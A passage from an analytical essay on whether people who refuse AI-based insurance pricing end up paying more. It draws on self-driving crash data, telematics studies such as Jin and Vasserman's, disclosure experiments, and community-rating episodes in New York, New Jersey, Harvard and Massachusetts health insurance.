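Liu and colleagues prove that capping the anonymous price at what it would be without data leaves every customer at least as well off as before. In this example, the sellers' revenue still rises slightly under the cap, so the marketplace would keep offering the data, but in other cases it would stop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to work out what the price without data would have been.

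The cap works so well partly because the sellers have no costs, so it only reduces their profit. But if premiums for people who refuse must be lower than the cost of their claims, an insurer will recover the shortfall from its other customers, as in the previous section.

### Self-driving cars as the best case for a price

Asking for a human underwriter doesn't change how a driver drives. But if she switches off software that drives better than she does, she becomes more likely to hit someone. The person she hits had no say in her choice, so it seems fair that she should pay more for it.

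The evidence is strongest for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results. They found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

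At the human rate there would have been about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Chance alone could have produced a count as low as two injury claims if the true figure were as high as seven, but seven would still be a reduction of about 70%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, found something similar in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Washington reports that the institute considers the data promising but narrow.

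According to Waymo's own figures from September 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, with larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives 82% as the overall reduction. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

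Insurers still find it hard to turn this record into a price. When a group has few claims, actuaries average its record with a wider one, and the weight they give the group's own record is called its credibility. Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles and found credibility weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities, so even in the city with the highest weight, more than half of the estimate had to come from the wider record. Each software update may also change the risk, so old claims may not reflect how the current software drives.

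### A lower price for miles that software drives

The Waymo results don't justify Lemonade's half-price miles for Tesla owners, described in the first section. Waymo's cars have no human driver, whereas Bloomberg describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) as a driver-assistance system. Independent comparisons also require the number of miles the software has driven, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that only some companies publish this.

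Lemonade relies on Tesla's own report that FSD reduces crashes by 52% overall. The same report gives a reduction of 63% away from highways but only 14% on them. Since Lemonade takes 50% off every FSD mile, a customer who mostly commutes by highway gets a bigger discount than Tesla's figures support. Owners may also switch the software off in snow or heavy traffic, which would raise the crash rate for the miles they drive themselves and make FSD look safer by comparison.

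The discount began in Arizona and was due to reach Oregon on 26 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Lemonade expects to reduce the rate further as Tesla updates the software.

NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) explains that in states where the price depends on mileage, customers pay a base rate as well as a rate per mile. Suppose the base rate is $60 a month and each mile costs 6 cents, or 3 cents when FSD is driving. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month herself pays $120, while someone who lets FSD do all the driving pays $90, which is 25% less.

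The discount is only available to drivers of Teslas with recent hardware (Hardware 4.0). Someone with an older Tesla or any other make of car can't qualify, however carefully she drives. She pays the same rate as a Tesla owner who has refused, even though she hasn't refused anything herself.

### Whether people who keep driving pay more

A discount for drivers who use software doesn't by itself raise the price for everyone else. Suppose 100 drivers average $500 a year in claims, and 40 of them switch to software that reduces their average to $100. How the price changes for the other 60 depends on which drivers switch.

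| Who switches | Their average claims before | Their average claims after | Average claims of those who keep driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers | $500 | $100 | $500 |
| Careful drivers | $350 | $100 | $600 |
| Careless drivers | $650 | $100 | $400 |

The people who keep driving have to pay more only in the second case, because the remaining pool is riskier. They might pay less if software avoids crashes that their own mistakes would have caused, but they could pay more if self-driving cars are expensive to repair. Courts might also come to regard driving oneself as careless. Lobel notes that accident law already includes duties of care and state-of-the-art safety standards.

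In the second case, a discount for one group becomes a penalty for the other. A driver can tell the difference by comparing her premium with what she used to pay, because her neighbour's premium can fall without raising hers. If hers rises from $500 to $600 only because careful drivers have left the pool, she is paying a penalty for doing what she has always done.

A cap at the old price, like the one Liu and colleagues propose, is affordable here. Keeping the 60 drivers at $500 would leave a shortfall of $6,000, or $150 for each of the 40 who switched. Those 40 would then pay $250, half the old price that the others still pay, so people would still have a reason to switch. Like the price limits in the previous section, the cap would have to apply to every insurer.

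AI pricing leaves much less room for compromise than AI driving. Software that drives better than people reduces total claims, in this example from $50,000 to $40,000, and the savings can be used to protect people who refuse it. Apart from savings on staff, software that only sets prices just moves costs from some customers to others.

### When using AI becomes the expensive choice

Some insurers have moved in the opposite direction and stopped covering losses that AI causes. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up a much broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect company directors and professionals against lawsuits. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

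These exclusions can make a human decision cheaper for a firm. Suppose a landlord saves $40 per application by letting software choose tenants, but once in every 10,000 applications a mistake leads to a lawsuit that costs $500,000, an average of $50 per application. If the landlord's insurance covers mistakes by employees but excludes those by AI, the software costs $10 more per application than it saves. The landlord might then be glad for applicants to ask for a person to decide.

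A landlord may lose cover even if a person is involved in the decision. Under a broad exclusion, a claim could fail if an employee relied on an AI summary of the application, so the landlord would need staff who read the documents themselves.

The pressure may not last. Insurers have few past claims to help them price AI mistakes, and they worry that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Some already sell separate cover for AI errors. If that cover costs the landlord less than $40 per application, the software becomes the cheaper choice again.

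## What happened when drivers and customers could refuse to be monitored

Whether market pricing makes refusal unaffordable depends partly on whether people who refuse have more claims, and on whether they stop refusing as the price of refusal rises, until almost nobody is left in their pool. Insurers' records can show both. The same facts determine how much a limit on that price would cost everyone else.

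Voluntary monitoring in car insurance is the closest test so far, though an imperfect one. A driver who declines a tracker withholds data, and software may still price her policy from her age, address and accident record. Because a driver who asks for a human underwriter withholds no data, evidence from trackers probably overstates how much her request reveals about her risk.

### One insurer's tracking programme

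Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large, unnamed American car insurer that introduced tracking sometime between 2012 and 2016. The insurer gave them records of the prices, cover and claims of more than a million drivers in 22 states. They also worked out what its five main rivals in each state would have charged the same drivers. To study how drivers chose, they focused on 283,000 customers in three neighbouring Midwestern states.

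The insurer invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking. Customers knew this, but the insurer didn't tell them how their driving would translate into a discount. Everyone who joined got a discount for the first six months, however they drove, and it averaged 4.6%. After that, their renewal prices depended on their driving scores, and the average discount was about 7%. Customers who declined paid the ordinary price.

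Most customers declined to be monitored. In the three states, about 15% of eligible customers completed monitoring. Since 27% of those who started dropped out, roughly 21% must have started.

Nearly all the drivers who quit the monitoring program did so in the first two months, when the insurer showed them their projected discount and let them leave without a penalty. Much like someone who asks for human review, they had seen roughly what the software would charge before they refused. They had 4% fewer claims than people who never joined, which suggests they were not the worst drivers.

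### What refusing revealed about a driver

In the six months after the device was removed, drivers who had finished the programme had 22% fewer claims than drivers who had not. Refusal was therefore a sign of higher risk, as the pessimistic view predicts, but a crude one, because many poor drivers had also volunteered. The best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

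People also drove more carefully while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same months. They found that drivers had 23% fewer claims while monitored. Monitoring lasted only 142 days on average, so a full six months would have cut claims by about 30%. This temporary care explains 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers during that period. An insurer that looked only at those months would have thought people who refused were much riskier than they were.

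Even the lasting gap of 22% justifies only a small surcharge, because most of the insurer's customers refused. If 15% of customers join and have 22% fewer claims than the rest, the rest cost just 3.4% more than the overall average. For the driver in the first section, who has $180 of expected claims based on her record, this adds $6 to her expected claims and $8 to her premium. Her insurer added $50, half for higher claims and half for suspicion. The same figures would justify a discount of about $44 for customers who accept monitoring.

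### Why the unmonitored pool did not unravel

The insurer kept prices the same for unmonitored customers when it introduced the programme, mainly because some state regulators disliked any price increase, according to Jin and Vasserman. The unchanged price is weak evidence of what an insurer would do without that regulatory pressure.

Jin and Vasserman estimated a model of drivers' choices and found that the average driver behaved as though being monitored would cost her $93, or 12% of a year's premium. For many people the offer was worth less than that. A driver who paid the average $380 for six months of liability cover would have saved about $17 in the first six months and, with an average renewal discount, about $27 in the next six. Jin and Vasserman assumed that drivers look only one year ahead. If drivers expected to keep the discount for longer and still refused, they must have disliked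 monitoring more than the estimate suggests.

In the simple model of unraveling described earlier, only 19% of customers refuse if each would pay $93 to do so. About 85% of the real insurer's customers refused. One reason is that a careful customer who accepts in the model pays exactly her own expected claims, which can save her hundreds of dollars, while the real insurer kept part of the savings. The other is that the price of refusing never rose, so when some careful drivers accepted monitoring, the next group had no new reason to do the same.

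Jin and Vasserman then let the insurer in their model set its most profitable prices. It raised the price for unmonitored customers by only 2.7% and offered 22.1% off the first six months to those who agreed to monitoring. A bigger surcharge would have sent too many customers to rivals that sold cheap cover without monitoring. Without rivals, a large enough surcharge would have forced every driver to accept monitoring, because the law requires drivers to have liability cover.

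Competition therefore protected people who refused monitoring, contrary to the pessimistic view. But no other insurer in the three states offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. If rivals had also moved their careful drivers onto monitored policies, their prices for everyone else would have been higher.

### Whether the reluctance will last

The $93 covers several kinds of reluctance that Jin and Vasserman could not separate, including the nuisance of the device, the effort of driving gently, the loss of privacy and misunderstanding of the offer. Some of these have probably weakened, though a dislike of surveillance may last longer. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance* describes insurers collecting data through phone apps or directly from connected cars, so drivers no longer have to wait for a device in the post.

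*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin 2019) distinguishes people who value privacy for its own sake from people who value it because of what their data would reveal. Someone may find a smart thermostat creepy even though she does nothing at home that she would hide, while a risky driver may avoid a tracker because he expects a bad score. If most people who refuse monitoring do so because they value privacy for its own sake, their refusal is a weak predictor of their insurance claims.

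Jin and Vasserman's results suggest that riskier drivers were more reluctant to accept monitoring, even after allowing for the smaller discounts they could expect. But the average driver was reluctant too, and many who refused would have saved money by joining. As the nuisance of monitoring disappears, some of these careful but busy drivers will probably accept. Those who still refuse would then be a mix of committed refusers and risky drivers, and the premium for refusing would depend on the proportion of each.

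### What happens if rivals can see the data

The insurer kept its monitoring scores private, so rivals could not tell which of its customers were safe drivers. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule requiring the insurer to share them. Rivals could then offer safe drivers better prices at renewal. The insurer would earn less from the scores, so it would spend less on persuading drivers to accept monitoring.

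| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Surcharge for declining | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Share of all drivers in the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's yearly profit per driver | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Average customer's yearly gain over actual prices | $0 | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude that the rule would hurt customers, who would gain $2.20 a year instead of the $4.70 they would gain under the insurer's most profitable prices. The insurer never charged those prices, and customers would still be slightly better off under the rule than they actually were.

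People who refuse monitoring have a further reason to like the rule, because their surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 1.6% according to Jin and Vasserman's table, or 0.8% according to their text. Monitored drivers with bad scores could no longer leave those scores behind by changing insurer. The simulation also assumes that rivals don't start their own monitoring programmes, but by 2017 insurers with more than 60% of the American market had such programmes.

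### How people and software interpret silence

Unraveling requires the insurer to be suspicious enough of people who stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory experiments in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another, who then had to act on it. The first players showed good news and hid bad news. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Players with something to hide predicted the others' reactions fairly accurately, and how much they hid depended on the reaction they expected.

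A small example shows why feedback matters. Suppose one person has a secret whole number from 1 to 5, can reveal or hide it, and wants another person to guess high. If guessers say 2.5 whenever the number is hidden, anyone with a 1 or a 2 gains by hiding it. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so the guesses are on average a point too high. Once guessers learn this from feedback and lower their guess to 1.5, anyone with a 2 does better to reveal it, and only the 1s stay hidden.

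People also seem more willing to keep some kinds of information private than others. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2014) ran an experiment in which workers could pay to reveal how productive they were. Each worker who did so made those who hadn't look worse. Unraveling was common, but less common than theory predicts, and fewer people revealed the information when it was described as their health. This gives some reason to expect refusal to remain more common in life insurance than in car insurance, although the stakes in the experiment were much smaller than those for a mortgage applicant buying life cover.

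An insurer's pricing software is unlikely to repeat the guessers' mistake for long, because claims provide the repeated feedback that many players lacked. If 85% of customers refuse monitoring, the software has many of their claims to learn from. It could still go wrong if its designers treated refusal as an ordinary gap in the data and filled in the average score, because bad drivers would then refuse monitoring to get that average.

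*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) addresses the problem that people choose which facts to hide based on how the software treats missing ones. One of its solutions adapts logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, so that nobody can gain by hiding anything.

That standard would be harsh for insurance. Suppose three drivers look identical on paper, but tracking would show that their premiums should be $200, $250 and $350. To ensure that none of them gains by refusing, an insurer must charge at least $350 for an untracked policy, although the three premiums average $267. A careful driver who refused because she dislikes surveillance would pay as much as the riskiest driver she resembles. People in the experiments judged those who withheld information too favorably, but software designed to stop people from hiding information would rate anyone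 who withheld it as the worst case.

### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Tracking has spread steadily since the years that Jin and Vasserman studied. The consumer survey company J.D. Power found that 16% of American car insurance customers were in a telematics programme in 2022, twice the share in 2016, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Usage-Based Auto Insurance Takes Center Stage as Satisfaction Flatlines, J.D. Power Finds* (2022). J.D. Power's June 2026 figure was 20%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026). The figures come from different surveys, but they suggest growth of about one percentage point a year, with no sign of the acceleration that unraveling would cause.

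The total may lag behind what new customers are choosing. In the 2026 survey, 30% of people who had recently shopped for car insurance were in a programme, as were 34% of those who had bought from a new insurer. If those shares spread to the whole market, drivers who refused would look riskier on average even if nobody's driving changed. The table below holds the 22% gap in claims from Jin and Vasserman's study constant and varies only the share of customers who accept. The last column applies the result to a driver with $180 of expected claims.

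| Share who accept monitoring | Claims of those who refuse, compared with everyone's average | Justified surcharge for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.4% higher | $8 |
| 20% | 4.6% higher | $10 |
| 34% | 8.1% higher | $18 |
| 50% | 12.4% higher | $28 |
| 90% | 24.7% higher | $56 |

The real gap could widen or narrow as more people accept monitoring. If it stayed at 22%, the $50 that the driver's insurer charged for higher claims and suspicion would be reasonable only if most people in the market had accepted it.

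Many of the 80% of drivers without a tracker were probably never offered one, so their claims are poor evidence about people who refuse. Only 17% of insurers offered telematics to people shopping for a policy, according to the J.D. Power figures in Insurance Journal's *Customers’ Search for Better Auto Rates Has UBI Heating Up* (2026).

Consumers' Checkbook reports that many insurers offer discounts of up to 30% or 40%, but the average renewal discount in Jin and Vasserman's data was about 7%. The insurer in their study could also raise a customer's price for a bad score, but it rarely did, perhaps because customers who got no discount were quick to leave when the price went up.

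Switching insurers has become easier since then. The average shopper in J.D. Power's 2026 survey got 3.5 quotes, the most in the survey's history. The customers Jin and Vasserman studied were passing up an average of $284 a year by staying with their insurer. If comparison apps and AI tools make people less passive, an insurer that charges people who refuse monitoring far more than their extra claims cost will find it harder to keep them.

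Customers can't avoid tracking by paying a surcharge if an insurer won't sell cover without it. Requiring information is not new in insurance. *Discussion of “Buying Data from Consumers”* (Collard-Wexler, 2019) points out that life insurers have long wanted medical records and home insurers have long asked about fire alarms. In car insurance, Lemonade already makes tracking a condition of its discount for Tesla drivers. The best-known attempt to go further was in life insurance.

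### Life insurance tied to fitness tracking

On 19 September 2018, John Hancock, one of the oldest American life insurers, stopped selling traditional policies and began selling only "interactive" ones. Rick Swedloff, a law professor at Rutgers, described the change in ProMarket, a blog on competition. The new policies let policyholders record their exercise, diet and habits such as smoking through wearable devices, phone apps and websites. Those who exercise or prove they bought healthy food earn lower premiums, gift cards and other rewards.

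Customers who do none of this "presumably get higher rates and no rewards", Swedloff writes. They are worse off than before only if their own premiums have risen. Checking this would require the premiums of untracked customers of the same age and health before and after September 2018, which Swedloff does not give. John Hancock's change therefore shows that an insurer can make tracking part of every policy, but not how much it costs customers to ignore it.

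He expects part of the burden to fall on people who have little choice. Someone with two jobs and no supermarket nearby may accept every device on offer and still earn few rewards. He also worries that healthy customers will be stuck with John Hancock, because it owns the record of their good habits and they can't take it to a rival. A rule like the one Jin and Vasserman simulated would help with that, though it might make the rewards smaller.

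### Drivers whom nobody properly asked

All of this evidence concerns people who knew they had a choice. In the United States, some drivers appear to have had their data sold without knowing it. Ross's *Every day, data collectors learn more about us than we suspect* retells a *New York Times* story about a Seattle man who had never been responsible for an accident. When the premium for his Chevrolet Bolt rose by 21%, he asked why and learned that LexisNexis, a data broker that supplies insurers, had a 258-page report on his driving. His case can't show how much of the rise was due to the report, but he had no opportunity to refuse beforehand.

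General Motors (GM) collected location and driving data through OnStar, its connected-car service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM used a misleading enrolment process and sold the data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices* (2026), the agency said that drivers often did not understand that they were enrolled or that their data would go to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people that insurers use.

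The FTC's final order of January 2026 bans GM for five years from giving consumer reporting agencies data on drivers' location or driving. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects or shares data from connected cars, with some exceptions. During that time it must let drivers opt out of collection and ask it to delete their data.

*GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data* (Richards, 2026) reports that GM agreed in October 2026 to pay 35 states and Washington, D.C., $220 million to settle similar claims. A nationwide class action by drivers remains. *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that GM argues its user terms allowed the sharing. The drivers dispute that they consented to that much sharing.

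The car insurer Allstate faces a similar accusation over tracking people through their phones. In January 2025, Texas sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that they paid app developers to build Arity's tracking software into ordinary phone apps, then used the data to price insurance and sold it to other insurers.

Buying driving data from a broker saves an insurer the cost of persuading people to be monitored. In Jin and Vasserman's simulation, the most profitable way to recruit drivers was to offer 22.1% off their first six months, and most people still refused. A broker's file can include people who refused. Refusing then no longer protects them, and the insurer learns nothing from their refusal because it can look up their driving.

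Peppet expected customers to unite against secret data collection but not against voluntary discounts, and the cases against GM fit his prediction. However, the FTC's order covers consent but does not limit what insurers charge. A GM owner can now opt out of collection, but her insurer may still charge her more than a neighbour who shares his data.

### The experiment that is missing

An insurer could test the pessimistic view by randomly assigning new customers different surcharges for declining a tracker, then following the claims of those who still decline. Most of the insurer's rivals would also need to use tracking, unlike in Jin and Vasserman's study.

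Suppose an insurer adds a $10 surcharge for people who refuse monitoring, then passes on any later increase in their average claims. If each extra $10 drives away enough careful drivers to raise that average by $2, the increases shrink quickly and the surcharge settles at $12.50. If each extra $10 raises the average by $9, the surcharge settles at $100. If it raises the average by $10 or more, the surcharge keeps rising until the group that refuses has no people, or no careful drivers, left to lose.

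A second group could share all their data but ask for a human underwriter. If their claims matched those of similar customers who accepted AI pricing, insurers would have no grounds for treating an objection to software as a sign of bad driving.

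## What happened when health insurers had to charge everyone the same

As the price-equality example showed, a ban on charging people more for refusing AI pricing could turn into community rating, where insurers charge everyone the same price. Critics say community rating destroys the insurance market through a death spiral, in which healthy people leave, prices rise, and more people leave. Supporters reply that most people keep their insurance, at least if the law gives healthy people a reason to stay. American health insurance can help test these claims because states and employers have tried a single price both with several kinds of supporting measures and with almost none.

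Most of these laws also included guaranteed issue, a rule that insurers must accept every applicant. Without that rule, an insurer could charge one price and turn sick people away. But the rule also lets healthy people save money by waiting until they are ill to buy insurance. Seven states, including New York and New Jersey, used both rules, according to an essay from NIHCM, an American health research foundation.

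### New York, where people kept their insurance but bought less of it

From April 1993, New York insurers had to charge a 25-year-old as much as a 60-year-old for the same plan. The rule covered people who bought their own insurance and firms with 3 to 50 employees. State officials mainly wanted to help the non-profit Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which already charged everyone the same and were losing healthy customers to rivals that didn't.

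The early signs were bad. The insurer Mutual of Omaha raised its price for single men under 30 by 170%. Premiums rose by at least 20% for four in ten people with individual policies and fell by at least 20% for about two in ten. Enrolment in the two markets fell by 2.4% over two years.

But enrolment had fallen by 8.6% in the six months before the law took effect, and coverage was declining across the country. To separate the law's effect from these trends, *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (Buchmueller and DiNardo, 2002) compares New York with two neighbours, using household surveys from 1987 to 1996. Pennsylvania had changed nothing, and Connecticut still let insurers vary prices by age and sex.

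Over the whole period, private coverage among the self-employed and workers in small firms fell by 3.5 percentage points more in New York than in Pennsylvania. Among workers in large firms, which the law exempted, it fell by 1.8 points more. The law might have caused the difference between the two, a loss of 1.7 points.

Even that figure is doubtful, because it could easily be due to chance and because New York had begun to fall behind Pennsylvania well before the law. When Buchmueller and DiNardo used only the years from 1991, the loss disappeared. New York's insured population did grow older, as you would expect in a death spiral, but the insured populations of Pennsylvania and Connecticut aged in almost the same way.

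The law did change which plans people bought. In 1991, 22% of New York's small firms that provided insurance offered a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a cheaper type of plan that limits the choice of doctors and treatments. By 1995, 52% did, and the increase after the law was about 23 percentage points larger than in the other two states.

This fits a standard economic model in which healthy people can avoid subsidising sick people by buying a more limited policy that sick people don't want, rather than by going uninsured. An insurer that sells generous policies then loses young customers, and its costs rise. It may report a death spiral, although its former customers are still insured elsewhere.

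The finding of no effect has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way, and it is weakest for people who bought their own insurance. Only about 8% of New York adults had an individual policy in 1988, so if a quarter of them had dropped out, total coverage would have fallen by two points, which is within the margin of error.

### New Jersey's shrinking pool

In August 1993, New Jersey began requiring insurers to sell individual policies to anyone who applied, at a single price, and its results look much worse. Monheit, Cantor and colleagues (2004), in *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey*, found that enrolment rose to 186,130 by the end of 1995, then fell to 84,968 by the end of 2001. Premiums doubled or tripled. The annual price for one person on the most generous plan they tracked rose from $4,245 in 1996 to $10,231 in 2000.

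The average age of new adult members rose from 41.9 in 1996 to 48.4 in 2002. Individual coverage fell by 41% in New Jersey between 1996 and 2000 but by only 4% across the country, so the decline was not simply a national trend.

Several other things went wrong at the same time. New Jersey let insurers pass some of their losses on to competitors, which encouraged small insurers to attract customers with very low prices. When their losses turned out larger than expected, they raised prices sharply. One raised its price for a common plan by 415% in two years, while the average price among the largest insurers rose by 20%. Eight small insurers accounted for about half of the enrolment lost over those two years.

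The state also closed its subsidy for low-income buyers to new applicants at the end of 1995. The subsidy had supported at most about 20,000 people, so closing it can explain no more than a fifth of the total decline. A strong job market probably contributed more to the decline. The number of residents with insurance through an employer rose from 4.7 million in 1996 to 5.3 million in 2000, when an employee's share of the premium averaged only $486 a year.

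Even so, enrolment kept falling by about 3% a quarter after 1998, by which time the state had tightened the loss-sharing rules and most of the small insurers' customers had left. Monheit and colleagues thought the market was heading for collapse. But they declined to blame community rating, because they had no similar state without the rule to compare with New Jersey.

The market did not collapse when expected. Enrolment stabilised in 2002, according to a presentation by the Rutgers Center for State Health Policy (2005). This is hard to reconcile with a spiral that continues until no customers are left, but it is consistent with one that stops once the remaining customers value insurance enough to pay a high price for it.

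### Why the two states look so different

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Someone who left New Jersey's individual market for a job with insurance counts as a loss to that market, while someone who made the same move would still count as insured in the New York study. New Jersey's figures therefore show that the pool shrank, but not how many people became uninsured.

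The two studies also covered mainly different buyers. Most of the New Yorkers affected were in small firms, where an employer chooses the plan and usually pays part of the premium. A healthy 25-year-old would save only $40 a month by refusing a $200 policy if her employer paid the other $160. In New Jersey's individual market, she would have had to pay the full $200.

Individual buyers also decide when to buy insurance. Half of the Americans who bought individual insurance at the time kept it for five months or less, often to fill a gap between jobs. People in such a market can easily drop coverage when they feel well and buy it again when they need treatment, although insurers could temporarily refuse to cover illnesses they already had.

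A driver who refuses AI pricing is more like the individual buyer in New Jersey, because nobody else pays part of her premium and she can change her mind at every renewal.

### The plan that died at Harvard

Harvard University's health plans for staff show that a generous plan can unravel even when almost everyone stays insured. Each plan charged all its members the same price for the same type of policy, whatever their health. Staff could choose one of five HMOs or a more generous plan with a wider choice of doctors. About 20% preferred the generous plan. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, studied what happened after Harvard changed how it subsidised the plans.

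Until 1995, Harvard paid more towards the generous plan than towards the HMOs. In 1995 it began paying the same amount for every plan, so employees who chose the generous plan paid the whole difference in price. Two unions delayed the change for their members until 1996, which let Cutler and Reber compare staff who faced the new prices with staff who didn't yet. In 1995, enrolment in the generous plan fell among staff who faced the new prices but hardly changed among the others.

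Those who left were about four years younger on average than those who stayed. The plan lost money, so it raised its price, and more people left. Staff who left the plan at the end of 1995 had cost it $1,893 each that year, compared with $2,648 for those who remained.

| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly cost to a family of choosing the generous plan | about $500 | about $1,000 | about $2,000 | Plan closed |

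By 1996 only 8% of staff were left in the plan, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it. But each year only 1% to 2% of insured staff gave up Harvard's insurance altogether, and some of them may have joined a spouse's plan.

The new rule sounded fair because people would pay the extra cost of what they chose. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) uses a small example to show what went wrong.

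| | Cost in the basic plan | Cost in the generous plan | What the generous plan's extras are worth to the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | $40 | $60 | $15 |
| Sick person | $70 | $100 | $40 |

The generous plan costs $30 more to provide to a sick person and is worth $40 more to her, so she should have it. A healthy person should choose the basic plan. But if they both choose this way, the basic plan charges $40 and the generous plan charges $100. The sick person would then pay $60 more for coverage worth only $40 more to her, so she switches to the basic plan, and the generous plan has no members left.

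Only $30 of the $60 gap pays for better cover. The other $30 arises because the basic plan's members are healthier. Apart from the $25 for suspicion, the driver's surcharge has the same two parts. The underwriter's time accounts for $50, and the higher average claims of people who refuse account for $25.

Cutler and Reber estimate that losing the generous plan cost staff the equivalent of 2% to 4% of Harvard's health insurance spending. The university saved 5% to 8%, because insurers competed harder on price once staff paid the full difference in premiums between plans. Harvard therefore saved enough to compensate its staff, but most of the saving came out of insurers' profits, so society as a whole was initially worse off.

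Massachusetts offered its state employees a similar choice and kept its generous plan. The state paid 85% to 90% of the premium for any plan. In the early 1990s, the generous family plan cost roughly $2,500 a year more than an HMO, but employees who chose it paid only about $600 more. The generous plan still attracted sicker people. Among members aged 45 to 64, the heart attack rate was nearly twice as high as in the HMOs, after adjusting for age and sex. Even so, the plan's share of members fell only from about 30% to 27% by 1997.

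The subsidy also weakened insurers' incentive to cut premiums, because an employee might pay only 10 or 15 cents of a $1 increase. Between 1994 and 1996, HMO premiums fell by 2.9% a year for the state, compared with 9.7% a year at Harvard.

### A closer match for AI pricing

Human pricing could become like Harvard's generous plan, with AI pricing as the cheaper option. Compulsory car insurance would not prevent this, because drivers who switched to AI pricing would still be insured, just as Harvard's staff were when they moved to an HMO.

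AI pricing may attract low-risk people more strongly than Harvard's HMOs did. The HMOs charged all their members the same, so a very healthy employee who switched to one still subsidised other members. A careful driver who accepts AI pricing pays only for her own expected claims, so she no longer subsidises anyone.

Some countries have long run the two systems side by side. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance* reports that high-risk people gather in the public insurance pools of Australia, Chile and Germany, where premiums don't depend on individual risk. Germany's public pool survives partly because most employees earning less than a set amount must belong to it. A right to refuse AI pricing would instead let anyone leave the human-priced pool for a better price.

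The comparison has limits. Sick people had a special reason to stay in Harvard's generous plan because they highly valued what it gave them, but careless drivers don't necessarily value a human underwriter more than careful drivers do. The pool is also less likely to unravel if an underwriter can price each driver's record well.

### What a mandate did in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had community rating and guaranteed issue for individual policies from 1996, but for ten years nobody had to buy one. Insurers could charge the oldest customers at most twice what they charged the youngest. The market survived but stayed small and expensive, with premiums about twice the average in other states.

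A 2006 law then required most residents who weren't poor to have insurance or pay a penalty of up to half the price of the cheapest available plan. The working paper *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate* (Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski, 2013) compared the state with the rest of the country before and after the law. It focused on people who had no insurance offer from an employer and earned more than three times the poverty line, which excluded most of those who received new subsidies.

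| | Before the law | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Share insured | 70.3% | Up 19.4 percentage points |
| Average yearly premium | $5,871 | Down $1,143 (19.5%) |
| Average yearly claims per insured person | $5,271 | Down $621 (12%) |

Average claims fell after the mandate because the people who joined were healthier than those already insured. Critics had therefore been right that community rating without a mandate kept many healthy people out. The mandate brought most of them back without letting insurers charge sick people more.

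The mandate's share of the drop in premiums is less clear, because the state made other changes too. It opened a marketplace that made plans easier to compare, and it made insurers price individuals by the same method as small firms, whose employees were younger and healthier on average. Hackmann and colleagues estimate that a healthier pool would have lowered the premium by $438 if insurers had kept their old margins. They attribute the other $704 to smaller margins.

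The published version, Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), also finds that premiums and average costs fell significantly. But it estimates the yearly benefit of reducing adverse selection at $51.1 million, compared with $71 million in the working paper.

### Losing the penalty, then the subsidy

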